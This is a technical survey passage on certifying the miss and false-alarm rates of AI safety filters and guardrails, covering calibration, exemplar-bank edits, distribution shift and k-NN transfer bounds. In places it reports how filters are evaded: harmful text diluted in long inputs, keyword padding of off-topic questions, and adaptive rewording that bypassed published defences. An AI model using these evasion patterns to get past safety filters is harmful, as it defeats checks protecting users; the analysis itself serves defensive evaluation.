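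Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, show how a filter can have a valid bound on misses and still be poor. They study a simulated ball that has to roll through a maze without touching a wall or a block. An encoder turns camera images and the ball's position and speed into an embedding, which a classifier uses to score how dangerous a proposed action is. If the score reaches a threshold τ, the ball brakes instead.

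To allow a miss rate of δ, they take n hazardous actions held out from training and set τ to the k-th smallest of their scores, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. With δ = 2% and n = 598, k is 11. If the new hazard is exchangeable with the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the ranking. The filter accepts the hazard only if its score falls in one of the lowest 11 places, which happens with probability 11/599, or 1.8%.

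The argument requires the encoder and classifier to be fixed before calibration, but does not require them to perform well. If the scores were random numbers, the filter would still accept only about 2% of hazards, but it would also refuse about 98% of safe actions.

The experiment compared three embeddings at δ = 2%, with the same kind of classifier on each.

| Embedding | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused |
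|---|---|---|---|
| From the planner, trained without safety labels | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| From the planner, trained partly on safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate, trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

All three miss rates are close to 2%, and sampling error can explain the two slightly above it. But the separate embedding led to about half as many refusals. In a further test with the planner running, the ball reached 39% of reachable goals when the filter used the planner's original embedding. It reached 72% when the filter used the separate embedding, the same as with no filter.

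The planner's original embedding encoded almost nothing about the block, although the block was visible in the images. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on this embedding could not distinguish the two scenes in any pair. It met its target by being cautious everywhere, yet it accepted 15.3% of the hazards the block caused. A prompt filter has the same problem if its embedding places harmful and harmless prompts together.

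Their bound is also weaker than a PAC bound, because it averages over calibration sets. If many teams each drew 598 hazards and set their thresholds this way, about 35% of them would get a filter with a true miss rate above 2%, assuming continuous scores. Using the 7th smallest score instead of the 11th would reduce that share to below 5%, but the filter would refuse more often.

Classifiers that accept or reject inputs by distance have another disadvantage if distance separates the classes poorly. In *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), a neural network sorts small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes, and a rule then decides whether to accept each prediction or abstain. Gogulapati compared five scores for this decision. Two measure the network's confidence: its highest class probability, and the entropy of its class probabilities, which is low when one class dominates.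 A third is the distance from an image's embedding to the mean embedding of the predicted class. The other two combine several of these signals.

Gogulapati tested 21 thresholds per score, chosen without the calibration data, with 250, 500 and 1,000 calibration images. That makes 315 rules across all the scores, so each Clopper–Pearson bound used δ = 0.05/315. The table shows the share of test images accepted when the target was an error rate of at most 5% among accepted predictions.

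| Score | 250 images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Distance to the class mean | Nothing certified | Nothing certified | 62.0% |
| Highest probability, entropy and distance combined | Nothing certified | 67.7% | 80.6% |

Because δ was so strict, a rule could be certified only if it accepted at least 171 calibration images with no errors, or at least 220 with one. Rules based on the distance score accepted too many errors to meet this requirement. On the test set, 2.24% of predictions were wrong among the 70% of images the distance score ranked as most reliable, compared with 0.61% for entropy. At those rates, 175 accepted images would contain about four errors with the distance score and one with entropy. A poor score is therefore especially harmful when calibration data are scarce.

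Correcting for 315 rules also made the bounds conservative. With 1,000 calibration images, the entropy rule had a certified error bound of 4.0% but a test error of 2.05%.

This small study covers one training run on clean images and, despite its name, does not test distribution shift. It uses distances to class means, as the Latent Prototype Moderator does, and a nearest-neighbour distance might do better. It also bounds the share of errors among accepted predictions. That would be a poor target for prompt filters, because if only one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a filter that blocks nothing meets a limit of 0.1%.

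### Editing the bank

Premise 5 rules out the easy edits that make exemplar-based filters attractive. Updates are also hard to avoid. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail from the security company Sangfor that is updated when a new jailbreak technique or a harmful topic outside its training data appears. After each update, the old test result applies to a filter no longer in use.

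Repeating the old test after an edit to the exemplar bank does not give a valid bound if the test's results influenced the edit. Suppose a filter misses 30 of 300 harmful test prompts, and the operator adds those 30 to the bank. The filter will probably catch all 300 on a second run, because each missed prompt now has an exact copy among the exemplars. But the new exemplars help only with prompts that resemble them, so the true miss rate may still be close to 10%, even though zero misses in 300 would normally give a bound of about 1%.

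The safe course is to run a fresh test after every edit. With weekly updates and a bound of 1%, 300 harmful prompts a week, or 15,600 a year, give each certificate 95% confidence on its own. For 95% confidence that all 52 certificates are true, the operator needs 692 prompts a week, or about 36,000 a year. A single set of 692 prompts would have been enough if all 52 versions had existed before the first test and each had caught every prompt. Most of the 36,000 prompts are needed because operators choose each edit in response to earlier failures.

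Jawad and colleagues reduce this cost with a method called CRISP, which searches for a better instruction while repeatedly consulting the same test set. It restricts what the search can learn from that set:

1. A language model rewrites the current instruction, using only examples from the training data.
2. The method computes a bound on the new instruction's miss rate from the training data. If this bound is above the target, it rejects the instruction without consulting the test set.
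3. Otherwise it computes the same kind of bound from the test set. If the training bound is the higher of the two, the search receives only the training bound.
4. If not, the search receives a rounded version of the test result, and the method charges this to a limited budget. When the budget runs out, the search stops.

Each consultation also uses up part of δ. In this way CRISP found an instruction that met the target in all twelve settings, including the four where CPS had failed. Jawad and colleagues repeated the experiment on 50 random splits of one dataset at each of two targets. CRISP returned an instruction in 99 of the 100 runs, and all 99 stayed within their targets on separate test data. An operator could use the same procedure to choose between successive banks, since the proof treats the filter as a black box.

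The value δ limits the chance that a test produces a false certificate, but when a team keeps editing and testing until something passes, the share of its issued certificates that are false can be much higher. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) bounds this share by δ divided by the probability of passing. With δ = 5% and a one-in-ten chance of passing, up to half of the certificates could be false. In the paper's experiments on selecting safe training data, with δ = 10%, nearly all certificates were false on tasks where fewer than 5% of attempts passed.

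Some edits, such as adding a harmful exemplar, leave a bound on the miss rate intact. Suppose a filter like LADE blocks every prompt whose mean distance to its five nearest harmful exemplars is at most τ. Adding a harmful exemplar cannot increase that distance, so the filter still blocks everything it blocked before. Its miss rate cannot rise, although its false-alarm rate can. The same is true of a k-NN vote with a fixed k, because a new harmful exemplar can only replace a more distant one among the k nearest.

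This requires the embedding and threshold to stay fixed. LADE's procedure would recompute the threshold τ from the enlarged bank, and a lower τ could let through prompts that the filter used to block. In kNNGuard, as Ronchetti describes it, every edit shifts the distances between hidden states, so even adding a harmful exemplar requires a new test. In all of these filters, removing a harmful exemplar or adding a harmless one can raise the miss rate, so the filter needs a new test whenever an operator loosens the policy.

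## How deployment breaks the i.i.d. assumption

Premise 4 required the test sample to come from the same distribution as the inputs the filter receives in use. In practice, the labelled sample usually comes from a source distribution P, and the inputs in deployment come from a different target distribution Q. A filter h has error rate R_P(h) under P and R_Q(h) under Q. The bounds in the earlier sections limit R_P(h), but an operator needs a limit on R_Q(h).

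### Where the proofs fail

The finite-sample bound for 1-NN assumes that exemplars and new inputs land in a given cell with the same probability p. The probability that a new input lands in the cell and none of the n exemplars do is then p(1 − p)^n, which is never more than 1/(en). If new inputs land in the cell with a different probability q, this becomes q(1 − p)^n, which can be large. With 1,000 exemplars, the i.i.d. limit is 0.04% per cell, but a cell with p = 0.01% and q = 10% contributes 9%. Increasing the number of exemplars to 10,000 only reduces this to 3.7%, and if p = 0, adding exemplars from the same distribution doesn't reduce it at all.

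The same proof assumes that one function η governs the labels in both training and deployment. If the labelling rules change, a training example identical to the new input can still supply the wrong label.

Leave-one-out bounds use the fact that, under i.i.d. sampling, every example is equally likely to be among the k nearest to a new input. Under the deployment distribution Q, a few examples at the edge of the sample may be the nearest neighbours of most new inputs. If one of them has the wrong label, it can cause errors on a large share of those inputs but hardly any in the leave-one-out test.

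A held-out test doesn't need these geometric arguments, but it measures only R_P(h), and a larger test just makes that estimate more precise. *When Benchmarks Lie* gives an example of how much the two error rates can differ. A classifier trained partly on prompts from Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract secrets from a model, correctly labelled 99.5% of 27,728 held-out Mosscap prompts. If those prompts were an i.i.d. sample, the result would certify an error rate below 0.6%. With Mosscap left out of the training data, accuracy on its prompts was 79.4%. Leaving out a different dataset, Safeguard, reduced accuracy on that dataset by only 1.2 points, so accuracy on held-out prompts from the training datasets is a poor guide to the size of the drop.

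### Kinds of shift

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the probability that any given input is harmful stays the same. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter trained on current users' email and then applied to a new user. The users broadly agree on what counts as spam, but each receives a different mix of email. The same shift occurs when a company tests a prompt filter on its own staff and then opens it to the public.

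Sometimes only the share of harmful inputs changes. Suppose a filter misses 10% of harmful prompts and blocks 1% of harmless ones. Someone posts a link to the chatbot on a forum, and the harmful share rises from 0.1% to 5%. If the new harmful prompts resemble the old ones, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate stay the same, and certificates for those two rates remain valid. The overall error rate, however, rises from 1.0% to 1.45%. This is not covariate shift, because η changes wherever the text of a prompt leaves its label in doubt. For example, a prompt that had a 2% chance of being harmful now has a 52% chance.

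Posterior drift is a change in η, typically because a policy or the meaning of a word has changed. For example, a regulator may add a chemical to a list of controlled goods, so a filter must block questions it used to allow. The exemplars still have the old labels. If the new rule reverses the correct label for 3% of the traffic, an error rate of 1% can rise to 4%. The inputs may look the same as before, so monitoring them would not reveal the problem.

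Some inputs, such as prompts in a language absent from the sample, lie outside the old support, in regions where P puts no probability. This can be covariate shift, but the sample contains no direct evidence about such inputs. A k-NN vote still gives an answer, because there are always k nearest exemplars, however distant. Other designs default to allowing or blocking these inputs. LADE blocks only prompts close to its harmful exemplars, so it allows any prompt whose embedding is far from all of them. Trust the Typical scores a prompt by how unusual it is among safe prompts, so it tends to block unfamiliar prompts.

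Dependence between examples can invalidate a certificate even when P and Q are the same, as in the earlier example of a test set of variants of ten attacks. The usual rough correction for families of near-duplicates is to divide the number of prompts by 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. For 3,000 harmful prompts in families of 30 with ρ = 0.5, the effective number is about 194. If the filter catches all 3,000, the bound on its miss rate is about 1.5%, instead of the 0.1% it would be if the prompts were independent.

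Near-duplicates shared between the bank and the test set cause a different problem, because a k-NN filter can easily label a near-copy of an exemplar. Ronchetti therefore removed every harmful-content test prompt that shared its first 200 characters with a prompt in the bank. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation of prompt-injection detectors with duplicates removed across datasets and one threshold fixed throughout.

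Finally, users may adapt to the filter, which makes Q depend on h. People reword prompts the filter blocks, and wordings that get through may spread. Harmful traffic then moves towards inputs the filter misses, and can move again after every update. Testing on an unseen dataset does not measure this adaptation. *When Benchmarks Lie* treats it as a separate problem and cites Nasr and colleagues (2025), whose adaptive attacks bypassed twelve recent defences.

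### Two bounds on the error after a shift

If the size of the shift is known, an old certificate still gives some protection. One measure of size is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = sup over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. Here P and Q are joint distributions over inputs and labels, so changes in labelling count too. "The filter errs" is one such event, with probability R_P(h) under P and R_Q(h) under Q. These two probabilities cannot differ by more than the largest difference, so

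R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + TV(P, Q).

The other bound requires covariate shift. Let r(x) be the probability that the filter errs at input x. It is the same under P and Q because η has not changed. Let w(x) be the density ratio, which is how many times likelier x is under Q than under P, and suppose that w(x) is never more than B. Then

R_Q(h) = E_Q[r(X)] = E_P[w(X)r(X)] ≤ B · R_P(h).

The middle step rewrites an average over Q as a weighted average over P, which is also the basis of importance weighting.

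Both bounds apply to miss rates if P and Q describe harmful inputs only. Suppose a filter has a certified miss rate of at most 1%, and 5% of harmful traffic then comes from a new kind of prompt that the filter always misses. The miss rate is now at most

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.95%.

The total variation distance is 0.05, because the new kind has probability 5% under Q and 0 under P. The first bound therefore gives 6%, which is almost exact. A more precise certificate would hardly help. If the operator had tested ten times as many prompts and certified a miss rate of 0.1%, the rate could still be 5.1% after the shift.

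The table compares the two bounds for three changes in harmful traffic, each starting from a certified miss rate of 1%.

| Change | Distance | B | Bound from distance | Bound from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new kind makes up 5% | 0.05 | Infinite | 6% | None |
| An existing kind grows from 0.1% to 5% | 0.049 | 50 | 5.9% | 50% |
| Kinds making up half the traffic vanish, and the rest double | 0.5 | 2 | 51% | 2% |

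The distance gives a better bound than B when a small part of the traffic changes a lot, and a worse one when most of the traffic changes a little. Users who adapt to the filter are the worst case for both. If all harmful traffic moves into the 1% that the filter misses, the true miss rate is 100% and B is at least 100, so neither bound is below 100%.

*Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) separates the effects of inputs and labels. It replaces the joint distance with the sum of the total variation distance between the input distributions and the average of |η_P(X) − η_Q(X)| over source inputs. The second term is zero under covariate shift.

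The distance bound can be far too pessimistic. According to *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020), this is because it allows a classifier's errors to fall on any set, even one that classifiers of its type could never produce. For example, in *When Benchmarks Lie*, a simple classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from its hidden state 89.1% of the time, so the distance between a typical dataset and the rest is probably close to 1. The bound is vacuous at that distance, but leaving out Safeguard reduced performance by only 1.2 points.

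### Why source data cannot reveal the size of the shift

Both bounds include a number that depends on Q, and a sample from P carries no information about Q. A sample of any size from P is equally compatible with Q = P, where the distance is 0 and B is 1, and with a Q that puts all its probability on inputs P never produces, where the distance is 1 and B is infinite. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes the density ratio is bounded or known exactly.

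Unlabelled inputs from deployment help somewhat, but Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues point out that no finite sample gives an accurate estimate of the total variation distance for arbitrary distributions. Suppose P is uniform over a trillion prompts, and Q is either identical to P or uniform over a randomly chosen half of them. The distance is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. With 10,000 prompts from each distribution, the chance that any prompt appears twice is below 0.1%. Without repeats or known structure among the prompts, the samples look the same in both cases.

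One approach compares the source and target distributions, P and Q, only on events that a limited class of classifiers can define. It trains a classifier from that class to tell source inputs from target inputs. The method works for classes with a finite VC dimension, which rules out the class of all 1-NN classifiers. Better-than-chance accuracy on fresh data is evidence that the distributions differ, but chance-level accuracy does not show that the total variation distance is small, so the test cannot provide the upper bound that a certificate needs.

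A nearest-neighbour classifier can also fail under covariate shift when every target input is close to a source input. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David et al., 2010) gives an example on a line, with source inputs at ξ, 3ξ, 5ξ, ..., all labelled 0, and target inputs at 0, 2ξ, 4ξ, ..., all labelled 1. Covariate shift holds because no input has two different labels. A 1-NN classifier that stores all the source points makes no errors under P but misclassifies every input under Q, even though each target input is at distance ξ from a stored point, however small ξ is. Unlabelled target inputs would not reveal the problem, since they would look the same whatever their labels were. The example depends on η jumping between 0 and 1 over a tiny distance, so a guarantee under covariate shift also needs a smoothness assumption.

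*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) describes recent methods that receive labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and either produce a classifier or reject the task, which they may do if they detect a shift in the inputs. When such a method accepts, its error bound still contains a term for how well any single classifier from a chosen class can fit both the source and target labels. That term cannot generally be estimated without target labels.

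### Long prompts

One measured example of shift is prompt length in Ronchetti's audit of kNNGuard, an exemplar-based filter. The audit used banks of prompts of at most 256 tokens and tested the filter on inputs of up to 6,459 tokens. It covered Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it, which have about 4 billion parameters each, and tested detection of harmful content in the Aegis-2.0 benchmark and of hallucinations in HaluBench. Each HaluBench input contains a passage, a question and an answer, and the filter should reject answers that the passage does not support.

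The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen input that should be blocked scores higher than a randomly chosen input that should be allowed. A perfect filter has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. The table shows the mean AUROC over the two models for kNNGuard's hidden-state score, and for the final score that combines it with the sentence-embedding score.

| Task and score | Up to 256 tokens | 257 to 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
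|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content, hidden states | 0.742 | 0.682 | 0.554 |
| Harmful content, combined | 0.778 | 0.773 | 0.721 |
| Hallucinations, hidden states | 0.994 | 0.710 | 0.556 |
| Hallucinations, combined | 0.994 | 0.708 | 0.557 |

On long inputs, the hidden-state score was little better than chance for both tasks. Its near-perfect result on short hallucination examples did not predict this. The drop on HaluBench may not be due to length alone, because the bank of short examples came from one of the benchmark's six source collections and the longer passages may come largely from others.

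Ronchetti gives three causes. First, hidden states drift as a prompt gets longer, which moves long inputs away from the short exemplars. On HaluBench, the mean cosine distance to the 13 nearest exemplars rose from 0.706 to 0.869 with Qwen and from 0.676 to 0.842 with Gemma. A distance of 1 means two vectors are at right angles, so even the nearest exemplars were not very similar to a long input.

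Truncation is the second cause. The sentence-embedding model reads only the first 256 tokens, and in HaluBench the question and answer come after the passage, so truncation removed both from every long input and from more than 60% of medium ones. However, truncation explains little of the measured drop, because the sentence-embedding score was close to chance on HaluBench even for short inputs, where nothing was cut. On harmful content, truncation may even have helped. Harmful material ran throughout the long prompts, so the first 256 tokens were enough to recognise it, and they matched the length of the exemplars. The sentence-embedding score stayed at 0.785 on long prompts, which is why the combined score fell much less than the hidden-state score.

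The third cause is dilution. A single vector has to represent thousands of tokens, so one harmful sentence or one false claim has little effect on it.

Ronchetti then tried to repair the filter without training it. One attempt used a mixed bank with equal numbers of short and long exemplars. Another used two separate banks of 100 exemplars each, one for inputs of up to 256 tokens and one for longer inputs. Two further changes built on the separate banks. One was an embedding model that could process the whole input, and the other was window pooling, which scores the input at intervals of 256 tokens and averages the two highest scores. The table gives the mean AUROC on inputs of over 1,000 tokens.

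| Setup | Harmful content, hidden states | Harmful content, combined | Hallucinations, hidden states | Hallucinations, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short bank | 0.554 | 0.721 | 0.556 | 0.557 |
| Mixed bank | 0.672 | 0.876 | 0.570 | 0.554 |
| Separate banks | 0.722 | 0.886 | 0.607 | 0.515 |
| With the new embedding model | 0.722 | 0.828 | 0.607 | 0.522 |
| With window pooling as well | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.562 | 0.484 |

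The repairs worked for harmful content. Separate banks raised the combined score above its level on short prompts, took no extra time and left the results on short prompts unchanged. The mixed bank did slightly worse on short prompts than the original. Window pooling gave the best hidden-state score, but separate banks with the old embedding model gave the best combined score.

None of the repairs helped much with hallucinations in long inputs. Window pooling made the results worse, because the answer comes at the end of the input and the hidden states before it cannot indicate whether it is supported. On medium inputs, the mixed bank raised the hidden-state score from 0.710 to 0.853, while separate banks lowered it to 0.649. Ronchetti attributes this to medium inputs including lengths between 257 and 512 tokens, which neither of the separate banks covered.

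The successful repairs needed labelled long prompts, so someone had to know which shift to prepare for. The repairs also changed the bank, so any earlier certificate would no longer apply.

Filters without exemplars fail on long inputs too. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guardrail configurations, all language models trained or instructed to detect unsafe text. It hid short harmful or harmless samples in neutral Wikipedia text and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. The miss rate rose by 50 percentage points on average, while the false-alarm rate rose by only 1.3 points. WildGuard's miss rate rose from 13.6% to 99.9%, although about 40% of its outputs at the greatest length were not valid verdicts and were counted as errors.

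To separate the effect of length from that of dilution, Chen and colleagues also filled the whole input with copies of the harmful sample. The miss rate then rose from 15% to 33%, compared with a rise from 24% to 75% when neutral text surrounded a single copy, so dilution caused most of the increase in misses. In an October 2025 preprint, Ghorbanpour and Fraser similarly found that language models detected fewer harmful sentences as prompts grew longer, and did worse when harmful text made up very little of the prompt.

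One remedy in *LongGuard* is to split the input into segments, check each separately and block the input if any segment looks unsafe. With settings chosen by input length, this raised the average score of six guardrails by 22 points across five benchmarks. The score was F1 or the share of harmful inputs caught, depending on the benchmark. Splitting also gives a filter more chances to raise a false alarm. If each of 64 harmless segments had an independent 1% chance of triggering one, the filter would block 47% of harmless inputs of that length. Most test inputs were synthetic, so the size of the effect may differ in real traffic, but the decline also appeared when the filler was real conversations, computer code or Chinese text.

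### Added keywords and a change of language

Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi (2026), in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, study two other shifts. Their filter should refuse everything off-topic sent to a Japanese chatbot that answers questions about export controls. They compare two designs built from the same 86 on-topic and 86 off-topic questions. The centroid filter computes the mean embedding of the on-topic questions and refuses a new question if its cosine similarity to that mean is below a threshold. The support vector machine (SVM) separates the two classes with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side.

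Each off-topic question had between one and five random export-control terms added to it, to imitate users who disguise such questions. The table shows the share of 336 disguised questions that each filter refused, for five embedding models.

| Embedding model | Centroid, 1 term | Centroid, 5 terms | SVM, 1 term | SVM, 5 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 98.5% | 100% | 98.2% | 51.5% |
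| bge-m3 | 71.4% | 28.6% | 97.0% | 70.2% |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 55.1% | 8.9% | 98.2% | 68.5% |
| bert-base-japanese | 71.4% | 58.3% | 96.4% | 64.3% |
| sentence-bert-base | 78.0% | 19.6% | 89.3% | 56.6% |

Rzepka and colleagues conclude that the centroid filter is more robust, but the table supports this for only one of the five embeddings. With the other four, the SVM refused more of the disguised questions at both levels. On a second set of only 34 questions, the centroid also did better with bert-base-japanese once they had added four or five terms. The SVM was not robust either, since with every embedding its refusal rate fell steadily as they added terms.

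They suggest that the centroid filter succeeds with gemma2 because extra terms make a question less like a typical on-topic one, which pushes its embedding away from the mean. If that is right, the filter might also reject genuine questions that mention several controlled items. The experiment does not test this, because every question was off-topic.

The language test has the same limitation, because a filter that refused every question in English would also score 100%. Rzepka and colleagues translated the 34 off-topic questions into English and gave them to the filters built from Japanese examples. The centroid filter refused all 34 with three of the embeddings, 82% with bge-m3 and 79% with sentence-bert-base. The SVM refused at least 97% with every embedding. One of the perfect scores came from bert-base-japanese, a model trained only on Japanese, which may place all English text far from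 the on-topic questions.

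## What can be proved when only the inputs shift

The two bounds in the previous section treat a filter as a black box that errs on some set of inputs. Stronger results are possible for k-NN under covariate shift, because a nearby exemplar's label is informative whichever distribution the exemplar came from.

In the finite-sample proof for 1-NN, the steps that compare the labels of a new input and its nearest exemplar still hold under covariate shift, because η is unchanged. If η is c-Lipschitz, the expected error rate on target inputs is therefore at most

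2R*_Q + c · E[distance from a target input to its nearest exemplar],

where R*_Q is the Bayes error under Q. Only the later steps, which bound this distance, break down. In the earlier example of source and target points alternating at a spacing of ξ, c is at least 1/ξ, so the second term is at least 1 and the bound is vacuous.

What matters, then, is how quickly source exemplars fill the neighbourhoods of target inputs.

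### The transfer exponent

Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, measure this with a number γ, the transfer exponent. Let B(x, r) be the ball of radius r around x, and let Δ be the diameter of the input space, the largest distance between any two inputs. The pair (P, Q) has transfer exponent γ if there is a constant C between 0 and 1 such that

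P(B(x, r)) ≥ C · Q(B(x, r)) · (r/Δ)^γ

for every radius r up to Δ and every target input x, apart from a set of probability zero. If the inequality holds for one γ, it holds for all larger ones, so the theorems use the smallest. With γ = 0, the source gives every such ball at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the target gives it. With γ = 2, that fraction may fall a hundredfold each time the radius shrinks tenfold.

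Kpotufe and Martinet give four examples.

1. Some target inputs lie outside the source's support. A small enough ball around such an input has no source probability at all, so γ is infinite. This always happens when the target has more dimensions than the source.
2. The density ratio is at most B. Then every ball has at least 1/B times as much probability under P as under Q, and γ = 0.
3. The source density falls to zero at a point. Let Q be uniform on [−1, 1] and let P have a density proportional to x². The ball of radius r around 0 has probability r under Q but only r³ under P, so γ = 2. Among a million source exemplars, we would expect only one within 0.01 of zero, compared with 10,000 among a million target exemplars.
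4. The target has fewer dimensions than the source. If P is uniform on a cube and Q is uniform on a flat slice through it, small balls shrink like r³ under P and r² under Q, so γ = 1. In general, γ is the difference between the two dimensions.

In the last example the total variation distance is 1 and no density ratio exists, so neither bound from the previous section helps. Source exemplars still come arbitrarily close to every target input as their number grows, which is enough for k-NN to generalise to the target distribution.

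The exponent depends on which distribution is the source. The total variation distance, by contrast, is the same in both directions.

| P | Q | γ with P as source | γ with Q as source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0, 1] | Uniform on [2, 3] | ∞ | ∞ |
| Uniform on [0, 2] | Uniform on [0, 1] | 0 | ∞ |
| Density proportional to x² on [−1, 1] | Uniform on [−1, 1] | 2 | 0 |
| Uniform on a cube | Uniform on a slice of it | 1 | ∞ |

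Transfer from a varied source to a specialised target therefore works well, but transfer in the other direction may be useless. A shared support is not always enough either, because γ is infinite if the source density falls to zero faster than any power of the distance, as exp(−1/|x|) does.

### What a source label is worth

Suppose a learner has n_P labelled source examples and n_Q labelled target examples. The theorem assumes covariate shift and the smoothness and margin conditions from the section on excess error. Under the smoothness condition, η(x) and η(x′) differ by at most a constant times ‖x − x′‖^α, and α = 1 is the Lipschitz condition. The margin exponent β is larger when fewer target inputs have η close to 1/2.

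Kpotufe and Martinet prove that the best achievable expected excess error on the target, in the worst case over all distributions that meet these conditions, is a constant times

(n_P^(d₀/(d₀+γ/α)) + n_Q)^(−(β+1)/d₀).

The number d₀ combines the dimension d of the target with the smoothness of η. It takes one of two values:

- d₀ = 2 + d/α if Q is a doubling measure, meaning that every ball of radius r around a target input has probability of at least a constant times r^d. This rules out thinly populated regions.
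- d₀ = 2 + β + d/α if Q may have such regions, provided that the number of balls of radius r needed to cover its support grows no faster than (1/r)^d.

Ordinary k-NN on the two pooled samples, with a suitable k, achieves the upper bound. The lower bound applies to every learning method and matches the upper bound up to constants, under mild restrictions on α, β and d.

The expression in brackets gives the number of target labels that would do as well as the whole mixed sample. The table shows this number for a sample of a million source labels and no target labels, with a doubling target, α = β = 1 and d = 2, so that d₀ = 4. All figures are calculated with the unknown constants set to 1.

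| γ | Equivalent number of target labels | Best k | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63,000 | 250 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 32 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 52 | 7 | 14% |
| ∞ | 1 | 1 | 100% |

With γ = 2, halving the excess error requires the equivalent of 40,000 target labels. The team could do this by adding 30,000 real target labels or seven million source labels. Adding only a thousand target labels would reduce the excess error by about 5%. Target labels start to make a large difference when their number is comparable to the equivalent number in the table.

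The same γ matters less in higher dimensions, because the problem is already hard without the shift. With d = 10 and γ = 2, a million source labels are worth about 139,000 target labels, and the shift raises the excess error from 10% to 14%. But a large gap between the source and target dimensions makes source labels almost useless. If source embeddings spread over all 384 coordinates and target embeddings lie on a ten-dimensional surface, γ is 374, and a million source labels are worth between one and two target labels.

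### How neighbour distances produce the rate

The upper bound follows from the distances between target inputs and their neighbours.

1. k-NN disagrees with the Bayes classifier at x only if its estimate of η(x) is off by at least |η(x) − 1/2|. If the estimate is nowhere off by more than t, the margin condition limits the excess error to a constant times t^(β+1).
2. The estimate has two sources of error. Noise in the k labels contributes about 1/√k. The distance to the neighbours contributes at most a constant times the average of distance^α, because η is smooth.
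3. Distances to k neighbours are awkward to analyse when they come from two samples. Kpotufe and Martinet split the pooled sample into k batches, each with its share of source and target examples, and take the nearest example in each batch. These k examples are on average at least as far from x as the true k nearest, so a bound on their distances is enough.
4. The nearest example in a batch is farther than r from x only if every example in the batch misses the ball B(x, r). This has probability

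   (1 − P(B(x, r)))^(n_P/k) · (1 − Q(B(x, r)))^(n_Q/k).

For a doubling target, Q(B(x, r)) is at least of order r^d, and the transfer exponent γ then makes P(B(x, r)) at least of order r^(d+γ). With source data alone, the distance from x to its kth nearest neighbour is therefore about (k/n_P)^(1/(d+γ)). The best k makes the error from label noise equal to the error from the neighbours' distance.

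The source sample behaves like a target sample in d + γ dimensions. In the worked case, with d = 2, γ = 2 and a million source labels, choosing k = 100 puts the neighbours at a distance of about (100/1,000,000)^(1/4), or 0.1. Averaging their 100 labels leaves noise of about 1/√100, which is also 0.1. With β = 1, the excess error is therefore about 0.1², or 1%.

This argument bounds the estimation error uniformly, which works for a doubling target. For other targets, some regions are much harder than others, so the proof has to average the distance term over Q, which gives the larger d₀. In the same example, this change raises the excess error from 1% to about 1.9%.

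To prove the lower bound, Kpotufe and Martinet fix P and Q with the required γ and construct many functions η that cross 1/2 in different places. Mistaking one function for another causes a sizeable excess error on the target, but the functions produce labelled samples so alike that no method can reliably tell which function generated them. The input distributions are the same throughout, so a learner who knew both exactly would face the same difficulty. No amount of unlabelled data can therefore improve the rate, though it may improve the constant.

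k-NN attains the best rate without estimating the density ratio, so methods that reweight source examples by this ratio cannot improve on that rate. They also have to estimate the ratio, which Kpotufe and Martinet point out can be arbitrarily slower than classification itself.

### Gaps in the source

The transfer exponent depends on the worst target input. *Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) contrasts it with measures that average over target inputs. Pathak and colleagues introduced one such measure in 2022, the average of 1/P(B(x, r)) over x drawn from Q. For a single x, 1/P(B(x, r)) is the expected number of source draws until one lands within r of x. In the example with density proportional to x², the expected number of draws until one lands within 0.01 of zero is a million, while the average over all target inputs for the same radius is about 9,000.

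If target inputs fall outside the source's support with positive probability, the average of 1/P(B(x, r)) over target inputs is infinite for small r. *Harnessing the Power of Vicinity-Informed Analysis for Classification under Covariate Shift* (Fujikawa, Akimoto and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using the fact that the best prediction at x depends only on whether η(x) is above 1/2. If η(x) is far from 1/2, a training example some distance from x can be enough to determine that prediction.

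They define the vicinity of x as x itself together with all points x′ for which

2C_α · ‖x − x′‖^α < |η(x) − 1/2|,

where C_α is the constant in the smoothness condition. Between x and such a point, η changes by less than half of its distance from 1/2, so the best label stays the same. Their measure replaces 1/P(B(x, r)) with the lowest value of 1/P(B(x′, r)) in the vicinity before averaging over x.

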